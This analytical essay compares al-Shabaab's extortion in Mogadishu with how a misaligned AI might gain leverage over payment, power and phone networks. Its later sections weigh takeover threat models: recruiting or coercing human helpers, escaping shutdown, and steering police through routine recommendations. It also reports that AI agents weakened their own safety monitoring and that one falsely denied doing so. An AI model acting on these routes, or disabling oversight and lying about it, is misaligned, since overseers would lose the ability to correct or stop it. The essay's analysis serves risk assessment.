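Mogadishu's share of the money al-Shabaab collects is the best evidence that much of it comes from places where the group has no permanent presence. African Arguments attributes the same conclusion to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an American research institute. In a 2020 survey by the Hiraal Institute, a Somali think tank, 44 of 50 businesses in government-held cities said they paid the group. The sample is small but suggests that paying was normal. In November 2025, the UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2713 (2023)* found that the group could still extort money outside its own areas, "in particular Mogadishu", though the panel's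 finance expert had been at work for only about a month.

The government's 2022 offensive also showed that al-Shabaab's revenue was only loosely tied to the territory it held. Government troops and allied clan militias retook much of two central regions, but al-Shabaab had raised only 21 percent of its 2019–20 revenue in those regions. Little of the fighting reached the areas that supplied most of the rest.

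### Fear and predictable rules

Fear is the simplest explanation for the payments. Bahadur calls the threat of murder and other violence "the sinews that hold the al-Shabaab taxation system together", but he adds that displays of extreme brutality are fairly rare.

Other researchers report that many people also prefer the group's rules to the government's. Schouten's *Paying the Price* maps 204 checkpoints on Somalia's main roads in late 2022 and early 2023. Al-Shabaab ran 44 of them, and government forces or allied militias ran the rest. On most routes the government side's checkpoints cost more in total, and drivers preferred al-Shabaab's because they knew what they would pay. But al-Shabaab was not cheaper everywhere. According to Bahadur, al-Shabaab charged $270 for a medium-sized truck going from Kismayo to the Kenyan border, while the regional government charged $105, not counting any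 further demands at its other checkpoints.

Kluijver (2025), in *Al Shabaab Governance*, draws on 70 interviews conducted in or around Somalia between 2019 and 2022. He reports that people from Mogadishu travel to al-Shabaab's areas to have its courts settle their disputes, because government courts are slow and corrupt. Militants then enforce the rulings in the capital. The director of a Somali NGO told him that people found the taxes heavy but "fair", since they could predict them and appeal against them. Kluijver distinguishes this legitimacy from popularity, because few Somalis he spoke to shared the group's ideology or wanted to live under its rule.

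An essay in African Arguments goes further and claims that al-Shabaab is winning because it governs better than the state. It argues that people accept an authority whose rules are regular, whatever outsiders think of them, and so rejects the objection that rules backed by a threat of death cannot be legitimate.

Al-Shabaab's courts are the best evidence that it has real appeal, because plaintiffs choose to use them. But plaintiffs want rulings that the other party will obey, and the other party obeys partly because of al-Shabaab's gunmen. Drivers' preference for paying once rather than at every roadblock is weaker evidence, because they might pay nobody if that were safe.

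The taxes also seem less welcome than some interviews suggest. During the drought of 2022 al-Shabaab refused to lower its demands, and the resentment helped clan militias in central Somalia mobilise against it. The militias began fighting before the government declared its own offensive. *Playing the long game*, by Mubarak and Jackson, found that al-Shabaab provides security and justice in the areas it holds and gives civilians there some influence over how it governs. Most businesses in Mogadishu seem to get less in return for their taxes.

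Some people do seek the group out. GI-TOC describes a struggling construction company in Mogadishu that borrowed nearly $500,000 from al-Shabaab in return for 20 percent of the company's profits over six years. The company has since flourished, but it also owes al-Shabaab the usual taxes.

### Phone companies under two authorities

Al-Shabaab has collected much of this money over networks it does not own. Mobile money lets someone hold dollars in an account tied to a phone number and send them from a basic handset. According to World Bank figures that Chonka cites, more than 70 percent of Somali adults used it regularly by the late 2010s. *War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2023) explains how Somali companies built these services with almost no state to regulate them. Hormuud, the leading operator in the south, received the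 country's first mobile-money licence only in February 2021, after the industry had thrived unlicensed for a decade.

The government wants the companies to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Regulators ended a grace period in February 2023, but more than a year later they were still looking for ways to make mobile-money companies comply. Chonka thinks fear of al-Shabaab probably explains why few financial firms complied at first. In 2018 al-Shabaab and the Somali branch of Islamic State fought over who could extort money in Mogadishu, and gunmen killed 11 Hormuud employees in a single month. GI-TOC adds that financial firms worry about losing business and that the government rarely punishes them.

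The companies have some power of their own, however. *Mobile money, (dis)empowerment and state reconstruction in Somalia's conflicted digital economy* argues that they have taken on functions of a state and may limit how far the government can rebuild its authority. They can also defy al-Shabaab, as Salaam Bank did when it refused the group's order to stop paying soldiers' salaries digitally. Al-Shabaab reportedly retaliated by banning mobile money, but only in places it governed.

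The government's attempt to collect its own taxes through the network has also depended on territory. In August 2024 it introduced a 5 percent sales tax that mobile-money systems add to each purchase. Although collection was automatic, in early 2025 the tax still applied only in some central districts of Mogadishu, because the state had too little authority in the outskirts.

In January 2023 the government announced that it had frozen 250 bank accounts and 70 mobile-money accounts. Chonka reports that they held a total of about $320,000, an average of $1,000 each. The government later gave very different totals for the money it had stopped: $150 million in November 2023, $7 million in February 2024 and about $750,000 in May 2024. The last figure is probably the most reliable, since officials had little reason to understate their success. It equals about half a percent of what al-Shabaab raises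 in a year.

Money could leave an account before the authorities froze it. Officials suspected a textile importer of buying goods for al-Shabaab, and $13.7 million had passed through four accounts belonging to the company and its owner. When the authorities froze the accounts, less than $12 was left. In 2024 a financier stood trial in Mogadishu, accused of moving $12.6 million for the group in seven months through accounts in his and his relatives' names.

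The pressure on accounts had some effect. Since about 2022 al-Shabaab has reportedly moved towards cash, partly because digital payments leave records that the government might obtain. Cash is slower to move and easier to steal or seize. But unlike a purely remote tax collector, the group has people in Mogadishu who can pick it up, so it could manage without the accounts.

### Are hidden killers an armed presence?

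Al-Shabaab gets money and information from a city where the government has ministries, soldiers and the support of foreign troops. This looks like a problem for Kalyvas's claim that control requires a constant and credible armed presence.

Bahiss, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking armed group control*, object to territorial definitions of control in general. They argue that many armed groups control people beyond the places where their fighters are present, and that maps of territory and counts of violent incidents miss this. They propose looking instead at how a group influences people, for example by taxing them, settling their disputes, regulating their movements and deciding who receives aid. Afghanistan inspired the argument. Maps showed the government holding most districts there until shortly before the Taliban took over the country in August 2021 (Modern War Institute,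 *The Tyranny of Color-Coded Maps*). Staniland (2022), in *Rethinking “Control” in civil wars*, considers control beyond territory the most interesting point Bahiss and colleagues make.

The objection is convincing as a criticism of maps, since a map showing Mogadishu as government-held would leave out al-Shabaab's taxes. It is less damaging to Kalyvas, whose definition of full government control requires that officials can move about safely, which they cannot do in Mogadishu. In March 2025 a bomb hit the president's motorcade near his palace. That October, seven fighters drove through several checkpoints in a pick-up disguised as a security service vehicle and broke into a high-security prison. Mogadishu is therefore contested by Kalyvas's standard, and his theory allows both sides to get some help in contested places.

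His defenders can also reply that hidden killers are an armed presence. The calls to the SYL Hotel's owner came partly from Bakara Market, in Mogadishu. GI-TOC cites estimates that al-Shabaab may have compromised about a third of the city's police to some degree. The group's army is not far away either, since it set up new checkpoints on the roads into the capital in 2025.

This reply is mostly right, but it could make the theory impossible to test. If researchers infer from payment that killers are nearby, payment can never count as evidence against Kalyvas's theory. To test it, they would have to measure armed presence separately, perhaps by comparing assassinations and payments in each district of Mogadishu.

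Al-Shabaab also differs from the garrisons in Kalyvas's examples because its presence in the city is credible without being constant or visible. A shopkeeper may pay for years without seeing a gunman. The government is more visible but often cannot protect the people who obey it. In late 2023 it ordered businesses in Mogadishu to install security cameras, and many did. Al-Shabaab bombed some of those businesses. Several explosions in Bakara Market on 6 February 2024 killed at least eight people, and shop owners then received calls warning them not to install cameras. The UN panel counted ten more attacks on businesses that had installed cameras and on their owners in October and November 2024.

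Al-Shabaab's taxation of Mogadishu suggests a fairly narrow lesson for infrastructural control, which is that access to records and telephones can replace part of what a garrison does. A garrison that taxes a town has to find out what people own and punish those who refuse to pay. Al-Shabaab finds out much of this through property records, cargo manifests and telephones, although it still needs notaries and clerks to hand over the records. It uses assassins and bombers to punish people, and a small number of them can frighten a large city. A group with only the records and the phones could tell a shopkeeper exactly what he owed, but would need some other penalty to make him pay.

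### When the threat seemed to fade

Events during the government's offensive suggest that people did not pay mainly because they thought the taxes were fair. Businesspeople told GI-TOC that many of them stopped paying when al-Shabaab looked weaker, after the government's early victories and the account closures. Some switched off their phones so that the group could not reach them, and others left for Istanbul, Nairobi or Dubai.

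By August 2023 the offensive was stalling. That month al-Shabaab attacked a newly captured army base and killed as many as 178 soldiers. Most of the businesspeople GI-TOC interviewed said they and others then went back to paying al-Shabaab.

This is the best available evidence on the question, and it supports fear over loyalty as the reason people paid. But it rests on what people remembered in 2024, and nobody counted how many had stopped paying. GI-TOC also heard that al-Shabaab's income from the port hardly changed. The government was threatening at the time to take away the trading permits of anyone who paid, so some firms may have stopped because they had come to fear the government more, even if they feared al-Shabaab as much as before. That seems less likely to be the main reason, since GI-TOC found no case in which the government carried out the threat.

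The SYL Hotel's owner refused to pay Al-Shabaab $12,500 in early 2024, apparently because the hotel was behind government checkpoints and near several ministries. On 14 March a suicide bomber and five gunmen attacked it, and the siege lasted all night. Al-Shabaab had attacked the hotel at least four times before, and officials often stayed there, so the refusal may not have been the only reason for the attack. Other owners could still conclude that refusing to pay put them at risk.

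There is no good evidence that businesses kept paying al-Shabaab after the threat had gone, and in Mogadishu the threat has never gone for long. A better test may be possible in Bosaso, a northern port where the Somali branch of Islamic State used to extort money from businesses. The UN panel reports that the branch was making about $4 million a year and that some firms closed or moved because of its demands. Regional forces began an offensive against it in December 2024, and the head of its assassination squad surrendered in February 2025. The panel does not say whether the remaining firms stopped paying, but researchers could probably ask their owners.

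## How far AI systems run payments, power and communications, and who could take them back

Al-Shabaab can collect money over phone networks it doesn't own because it has gunmen in Mogadishu to punish people who refuse. A misaligned AI without gunmen would have to get its leverage from the networks themselves. Whether it could depends on how much of them AI already runs and whether their owners could take back control. In late 2026, AI acts alone mostly in narrow tasks where each decision is small and has to be fast. In larger decisions, it usually advises people or waits for their approval.

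### Payments

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. A customer might tell one to buy the next book on some subject at the best price, and the agent would search shops and compare offers. In an International Monetary Fund note, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) propose dividing such a purchase into three layers. In the first, the agent turns the customer's wishes into a proposed payment. In the second, fixed rules check the proposal against sanctions lists and a signed mandate recording limits the customer has set. The third layer moves the money without reinterpreting anything. They want this separation because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, while a settled payment is legally final.

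Customers still approve most purchases themselves. Visa's product chief, Forestell, wrote in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (2026) that the vast majority of deployments kept a human involved, though more autonomous pilots were growing quickly. In a May survey for Visa, 23 percent of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle their payments, and 61 percent did if Visa secured the transaction. Visa has a commercial interest in that result. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Mastercard's digital chief expects people to delegate gradually.

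Companies are still preparing for AI agents to make payments more autonomously, though some early projects have shrunk. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa launched a new version of its wallet for AI agents in November. But Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) noted that transactions on x402, a standard that lets agents pay for online services, had fallen substantially. OpenAI had also withdrawn a pilot, apparently its checkout inside ChatGPT.

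Legal uncertainty also slows the handover of payments to AI agents. Britain's financial regulator said in March that it would consider new rules for agents' payments, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July the British government asked whether its rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments needed to change, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. Until the law is clear on who pays for an agent's mistake, banks have a good reason to make customers approve payments themselves.

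AI has gone much further in blocking fraud. Software gives each card payment a risk score from 0 to 99 and can block it within milliseconds. Visa says that AI automatically resolves 98.83 percent of transactions in Decision Manager, its fraud product for merchants and banks. A probabilistic score often determines whether a payment goes ahead, so the separation that Davidovic and Tourpe recommend is already incomplete.

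A blocked card is a very small selective cut-off, and AI carries it out alone. The merchant or bank can still override the software by changing the rules for declining payments or approving a particular payment by hand.

### Electricity

Most AI in the electricity industry forecasts demand, looks for failing equipment or helps staff find information. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the American cybersecurity agency wrote with allied agencies, describes where AI is used in industrial systems. Predictive models typically run near the machinery, and some controllers use small ones to balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Language models are more common in the business offices, where they sometimes use data exported from the control network.

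California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone further than most in using AI. It coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 requests a day to take power plants or lines out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that AI agents now analyse over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. The agents flag anomalies and cite evidence, but human reviewers make the decisions. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that sells the system, so his account of its benefits deserves some caution.

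That human authority could weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. Analysts used to spend a combined 40 hours or so a day reviewing the requests. If the operator came to rely on the time the software saves, reviewers would have less time to question the software's conclusions and could end up approving them as a formality.

Control rooms elsewhere also use AI to advise operators. EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the power industry, offers a tool that sorts alarms and answers operators' questions about them. China Daily (2025) reports that a "virtual chief dispatcher" helped a human dispatcher deal with a fault in the Chinese city of Jiaxing.

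A pilot in Xinchang county, in the same province, gave AI more authority. When solar output surged one June day, an AI dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to stop and reconfigured five lines, Xinhua reported. The agent acted on its own, but only on 10- and 35-kilovolt lines, which serve local areas. The grid company runs the platform and could presumably withdraw the agent's access.

AI also influences how much electricity customers use. Chinese "virtual power plants" pool batteries and customers who can adjust their power use, so that an operator can manage them together. Dialogue Earth describes one, with AI as its "brain", that sent a manufacturer an instruction to use less power during a cold snap.

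These projects are ahead of normal practice. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that grid companies are adopting AI quickly for forecasting and planning but much less for autonomous control in real time. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sees potential for AI in dispatching power and real-time control (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). Some people in the American industry have suggested giving AI agents the same access as vetted employees. An opinion piece on Energy Central objects that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it.

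### Phone and data networks

Mobile networks have made some of their own adjustments for well over a decade. The first 4G standards let base stations update their lists of neighbouring masts and shift traffic between masts without an engineer approving each change. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, people and software share decisions. At level 4, software finds faults and decides how to fix them, while people help set the goals. Several large operators are aiming for level 4.

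Engineers can override these systems by restoring an earlier configuration if they can reach the equipment. In July 2022 a faulty update at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms operator, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Its engineers relied on the same network to reach the failed equipment and to talk to one another, so they took hours to find the cause. Debit card payments failed across Canada because the system that handled them also relied on Rogers. No AI was involved, but the failure shows that an owner with the legal right to take back a network can still struggle to do so.

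### Handing systems over because it pays

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that a dangerous AI would not have to seize infrastructure, because people would already have given it control. MIRI is an American research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual tasks. The essay points out that companies connect the best available AI to whatever it can improve. In 2016, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. Companies soon treat such savings as normal and design new systems on the assumption that AI will be there. Any system that becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy.

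The essay illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that have equally good AI traders. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI outperforms people, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money.

This describes fraud blocking well, since a shop that checked every payment by hand would lose customers. It fits the grid less well, because a grid operator usually has no competitor in its area, earns little from deciding a few seconds faster and would have to answer for a blackout. Operators might still hand over control if the grid became too complicated for people to manage, but they can move more slowly than trading firms and have done so far.

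*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the whole of society, without assuming that any AI is trying to gain power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI and to reduce oversight that slows the AI down. The scale and speed of the AI's work may then make close supervision ineffective. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

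In Mann's account of infrastructural power, clerks and engineers have some influence over a ruler. If AI did their work, they would lose that influence even if the same government and companies stayed in charge.

Neither argument shows that people who hand over a task can't take it back. The MIRI essay says it is never acceptable to go back once lives depend on AI, and gives the example of a hospital that saves twice as many patients with it. OpenAI's withdrawn checkout is a minor counterexample, since few people depended on it. The fraud systems are a better test. A bank that turned its system off would face more fraud or decline more honest customers, but could return to simpler rules within days. A grid company that had let its dispatchers go would need much longer to go back.

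Many services would also have to be handed over to the same AI before it could use them together. Today banks, grid companies and phone operators use different models from different suppliers. According to the essay, this mix might last, but the leading laboratories are each trying to build a single system that is best at everything.

### Taking systems by intrusion

The other route to control is for an AI to take over systems that nobody has given it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

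The breach shows that an AI agent can enter a government system without permission, and that the authorities may not find out for months. It is weak evidence that an agent could run such a system, because reaching a data portal is very different from deciding which patients Medicare pays for. Nothing suggests that this agent had that goal.

In October OpenAI disclosed two other cases that bear more directly on human control. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a false denial makes human control harder because people can't override an action they don't know about.

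On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had described a marked rise in such attacks in November. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

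These warnings suggest that breaking into infrastructure is getting easier, which would help a misaligned AI as much as a criminal. However, they are mainly about people using AI as a tool, and do not show AI systems seizing infrastructure for themselves.

### Operators, crews and power cables

Neither the power grid nor the payment system has a single control room, so someone could object that nobody can take over either one. Texas has its own grid, largely separate from the rest of the country's, and thousands of banks keep their own accounts. An intruder would have to get into many organisations and stay in all of them.

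This objection is strong, but weaker where separate operators share a supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. AI may make shared suppliers more common, because a few laboratories supply the strongest models.

Operators can also fall back on manual control. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine in December 2015, staff drove to the substations, took back control of the switches and restored power by hand within hours. The companies had to work without some of their automated controls for much longer.

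The Ukrainian crews knew how to work that way, but crews elsewhere may forget. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for tasks that the firms think AI will soon do, so skills could start to decline before AI can do the work. Regular drills would slow the decline, but they cost money and bring in no revenue.

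Another objection is that software can't do the physical work a power grid needs. Storms bring down lines, transformers fail and power stations need fuel, so a grid that lost its repair crews would gradually stop working. Robots could eventually weaken this objection. State Grid, China's main grid operator, plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for work such as inspection, live-line repairs and emergency response, according to Li in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. The plan would cost 6.8 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, according to Yang in the *South China Morning Post*.

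State Grid employs more than a million people, so 8,500 robots would be fewer than one for every hundred employees. The robots would also need spare parts and repairs. For now an AI would depend on human crews, who could refuse to work for it.

The AI would need electricity too. Data centres usually have diesel generators, but without deliveries the fuel typically lasts only a few days. An AI that blacked out the region where it ran would soon endanger itself. The constraint is weaker if it has copies in several countries, or if its data centre has its own power station, though that would still need fuel and maintenance.

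Finally, people can physically disconnect an AI system. The owner of a data centre can cut its power, and a phone company can unplug a cable. But software can be harder to remove than the Soviet radio mast that French engineers blew up in Berlin, because someone may have copied it elsewhere. Khuhro notes that utilities can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own premises. The utility could then switch the model off, but the model's developer could not.

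### Would anyone agree to switch it off?

The MIRI essay accepts that people could physically shut down an AI, the internet or a grid, but argues that they would not agree to do it in time. A shutdown would hurt many people at once, the evidence of danger would be ambiguous, and respectable experts would argue against it. No authority is trusted by both left and right in one country, let alone by America, Europe, Russia and China together.

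The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The example is weak evidence about emergencies, because leaving the power on posed no danger.

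Two blackouts give a better idea of the harm, which would be enough to make a politician hesitate. The essay says that the 2003 blackout in New York lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and caused as many as 90 deaths. It also says that the Texas grid went down for more than two weeks in 2021 and that about 700 people died. In fact, the Texas grid operator ordered power cuts for about three days. The state's official count was 246 deaths, and the higher figure is a statistical estimate of excess deaths.

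But both blackouts came without warning, and the one in Texas came in freezing weather. They show the harm of losing electricity, though removing an AI from a control room need not cut the power. If CAISO switched off its agents, analysts would again have to spend a combined 40 hours a day on outage requests, but the power would stay on. The disruption from disconnecting an AI therefore depends on whether the service can run without it, and electricity service mostly still can.

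The Texas blackout also counts against the claim that nobody will order a harmful shutdown. As power stations failed, operators deliberately cut off power to millions of people because the whole grid was minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. They could act without a national consensus because they already had rules for what to do when the grid's frequency fell too far.

Governments have also cut off the internet when they felt threatened. During mass protests in January 2011, Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect, and almost all did so within hours. One that served the stock exchange stayed online for a few more days. The government restored access after five days, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown directly cost at least $90 million.

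In both cases one authority had the power to act and could see the danger clearly. An AI that behaved well until it was ready to act would give no signal as clear as falling grid frequency. Egypt also had to give orders to only a handful of companies in one country, whereas shutting down an AI with copies abroad would require several governments to act together. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger for a worldwide shutdown than for disconnecting one bank or grid. Countries could make this easier by deciding in advance who may disconnect an AI and on what evidence, as grid operators already do for power cuts.

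The essay also says that nothing like an off switch exists for advanced AI, but this has become less true. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of its models gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That system covers only OpenAI's own computers, and pausing research disrupts the public far less than withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

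### Breaking a service and running one

An intruder can disrupt a service by succeeding once, as the hackers in Ukraine did. Someone who wants to rule through it has to keep it working for most people, deny it to chosen people and restore it to those who give in, perhaps for years, while the owners try to force them out. Only this sustained control resembles holding a village, because a threat to cut someone off means little if the service may fail for everybody next week.

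Control of payments and phones is better suited to winning civilian collaboration than control of electricity, because accounts and SIM cards belong to particular people. Fraud software already approves or blocks millions of payments a day. A grid operator usually has to cut power to a whole line or district, although a utility can cut off a single household that has a smart meter with a remote switch. An AI that controlled the meters would still need to know who lived in each household and what they had done.

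Long-term control also needs constant work. Visa says fraud models have to keep learning because criminals change their methods. People trying to avoid an AI's cut-offs would change theirs too. SpaceX's hold over Starlink users depends on its engineers and rocket factories, because its satellites last about five years and it must keep launching replacements. Power grids also need replacement equipment, and a large transformer can take more than two years to arrive after it is ordered.

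An AI that seized these systems could therefore plausibly cause disruption, but it would probably struggle to use them to rule, at least while owners can send a crew to the substation. Being handed control by the owners would take longer, but it would give the AI working services, trained staff and regular supplies, and owners with their own reasons to leave it in place. The AI could keep that position only while those owners did not realise what it was doing, or could no longer manage without it. In late 2026 most banks and grid companies could still manage without an AI in that position.

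## Whether people would help an AI that controlled their infrastructure

Suppose banks and grid companies can no longer operate without a misaligned AI. The AI can grant or deny payments, electricity and communications to anyone it chooses, but it has no soldiers, police or armed robots and still needs human workers and informers. Nobody has observed such a situation, so predictions rest on history, models of bargaining and the human cases.

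### Recruiting allies before building an army

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, thinks hostile AIs could find human helpers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that are no smarter than people but extremely numerous. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

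People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need premises that nobody would raid. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent property and servers in their own names, which would make the arrangement hard for the authorities to notice. The AIs might recruit these allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment once AIs were in charge. The AIs might also threaten political leaders and chief executives, or make a deal with a government to defend their territory.

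These helpers would do much less than villagers do for a garrison. A few people would have to hide the AIs until the AIs had built or seized weapons. That makes the scenario more plausible, but it also means Karnofsky isn't describing an AI that rules through infrastructure alone. He lists ways to recruit people but gives no evidence of how many would accept.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a precedent for recruitment on a larger scale, describing military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Local allies made up 98 percent of Hernán Cortés's army while he was still fighting the Aztecs, and each victory brought him more allies. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, another contributor said that the Spaniards left local rulers in place and reused existing systems of tribute and forced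 labour.

Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztec empire for decades before it gave him tens of thousands of warriors, local knowledge, food and refuge, according to Oxford University Press (2021). It later pressed Spain to recognise it as semi-autonomous. But the Tlaxcalans had fought Cortés before they joined him, so they knew what his men could do. An AI without armed force could not show potential allies that it can fight, and in Kokotajlo's own account, winning battles is part of the process.

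The precedent fits better if the AI takes a side in someone else's conflict. A rebel group or an embattled government might welcome an ally that could read its enemy's messages and freeze the enemy's accounts. Either would already have fighters, who could protect the AI's helpers as well as their own. The AI would then depend on its allies' territorial control rather than replace it.

### Hiring people openly

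An AI might not need secret allies if it could pay people. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can offer money for physical tasks. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, gives inspecting a storefront, collecting a package and documenting an event as examples. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the platform said in July that more than 776,000 people had signed up. By early December it listed about 787,000 profiles, so growth had almost stopped. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, calls the site's success "symbolic for now".

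The sign-ups suggest that many people would consider working for an AI, at least if the work is legal. They provide little evidence about who would do a dangerous job or one that the government opposed.

The option of hiring people also casts doubt on the idea of human accomplices. If people could trust an AI's promises enough to help it seize power, they could presumably trust it enough to do ordinary business with it. The AI could then sell its work, buy property, employ staff and gain influence legally. Its employees would not need protection from the police, and it might have little reason to attack anybody.

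People would have trouble telling which AIs would stay peaceful. While courts could enforce contracts, an AI that intended to keep its promises and one that intended to break them later would both behave well, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence of what either would do once the courts could no longer stop it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines this problem with a model that political scientists use to explain wars. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a settlement both prefer to war, provided they agree on who would probably win and trust each other to keep the deal.

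Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 percent of everything. Fighting is then worth 24 percent of the total to the AI (0.3 × 0.8) and 56 percent to people (0.7 × 0.8). Both sides should prefer any settlement that gives the AI between 24 and 44 percent. But if the AI's chance of winning later rose to 70 percent, fighting would be worth 56 percent to it, and it would have reason to abandon the earlier deal. People who foresaw this might prefer to fight while they were still stronger.

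Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which makes such deals hard to trust. He suggests limiting that growth, and giving AIs property and contract rights so that trade gives both sides more to lose.

An individual helper would face the same difficulty with less bargaining power. A technician with the keys to a substation could ask for a lot, but the AI might no longer need the technician once it had them. Helpers would also struggle to judge whether the AI was likely to win. Goldstein notes that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that there is no record of earlier wars to learn from. Control of the power supply would be a less reliable sign of eventual victory than a garrison, because helpers could not tell how soon the owners might take it back.

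### Helpers with nowhere to hide

The biggest difference from a civil war is that the AI's opponents would hold all the territory. People who help a rebel group can move to a village it controls, but anyone who helped an unarmed AI would still live among human police, courts and prisons. The AI could not prevent their arrest, just as Israel could not protect its informers in Gaza.

Goldstein imagines AIs pooling money to fund their own police forces, which would protect AIs and might protect human helpers too. But an AI with a police force would have an armed presence, so this would support Kalyvas's theory.

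The lack of protection would matter less for small, secret jobs. The Ukrainians who registered Starlink terminals for Russia had no protection either, but they may have expected not to be caught. Secrecy can therefore partly replace the protection a garrison provides, although many of these Ukrainians were caught.

Much of the help might also be legal. Renting out a server or repairing a power line is ordinary work, and a helper who doesn't know that the AI is hostile has no reason to fear the police. Helpers would risk arrest once a government recognised the AI as a threat and made helping it a crime. By then the AI would need informers and guards more urgently, and they would be taking a much greater risk than the earlier helpers did.

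The risk would also vary between countries. Goldstein points out that states with weak political institutions are more vulnerable to civil war. They are also less able to find and punish an AI's helpers, so an AI might recruit more easily there. But weak states often have militias and gangs that could threaten the AI's helpers even if the police didn't.

### When a cut-off can kill

For some people, an AI's threat to cut off power or payments could be as serious as a gunman's threat. Someone on a home ventilator could die if the power went off, and a family without money or credit might soon go hungry.

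An AI would mainly need technicians, guards and officials, most of whom do not depend on medical equipment. It could still threaten a technician whose child depends on it, much as Shin Bet officers at Erez allegedly used patients' illnesses to pressure them.

A deadly threat makes it more dangerous to refuse, but it doesn't protect people who give in from the police. Courts might be lenient, though, since English and American law can excuse many crimes committed under threat of death or serious injury. An AI that made such threats might therefore unintentionally reduce the punishment its helpers expect.

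The state could also weaken the threat by moving the child to a hospital with its own generator. That would work for a few families, but hospitals would soon run out of beds if the AI threatened thousands. If the AI cut off whole districts instead, obeying it would protect no one.

### Police who need the same networks

The police also use bank accounts, phones and electricity. An AI that controlled these could delay officers' pay, listen to their calls or delete records linking it to its helpers. Many investigations depend on phone and payment data, so the AI could make arrests much less likely without physically obstructing the police.

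How much deleting records would help to hide collaborators would depend on their jobs. Someone who informs by phone leaves most of the evidence in systems that the AI controls, but anyone who walks past a data centre can see the guard outside.

Openly cutting off the police would probably be a mistake. Many forces have their own radios and generators, and officers without mobile phones can still knock on doors. Russian units kept fighting without Starlink, and the Houthis kept control of bank branches in Sanaa after some of the banks lost their foreign connections. The government would also learn from an obvious attack that the AI was hostile, and might send soldiers to the data centres.

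### Force supplied by human institutions

An AI would not need to win over the police if they could enforce its decisions without realising it. Governments already act on recommendations from software. If the AI chose whose account to freeze, whose taxes to audit or whose home to search, officials might treat its choices as routine orders. Its opponents would then face armed officers, and the people carrying out its decisions would break no law.

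*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how this could happen, although it mainly covers people who use AI to seize power. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use more of them and enforce laws selectively against opponents. A misaligned AI that prepared the cases might be able to do the same without the leader noticing.

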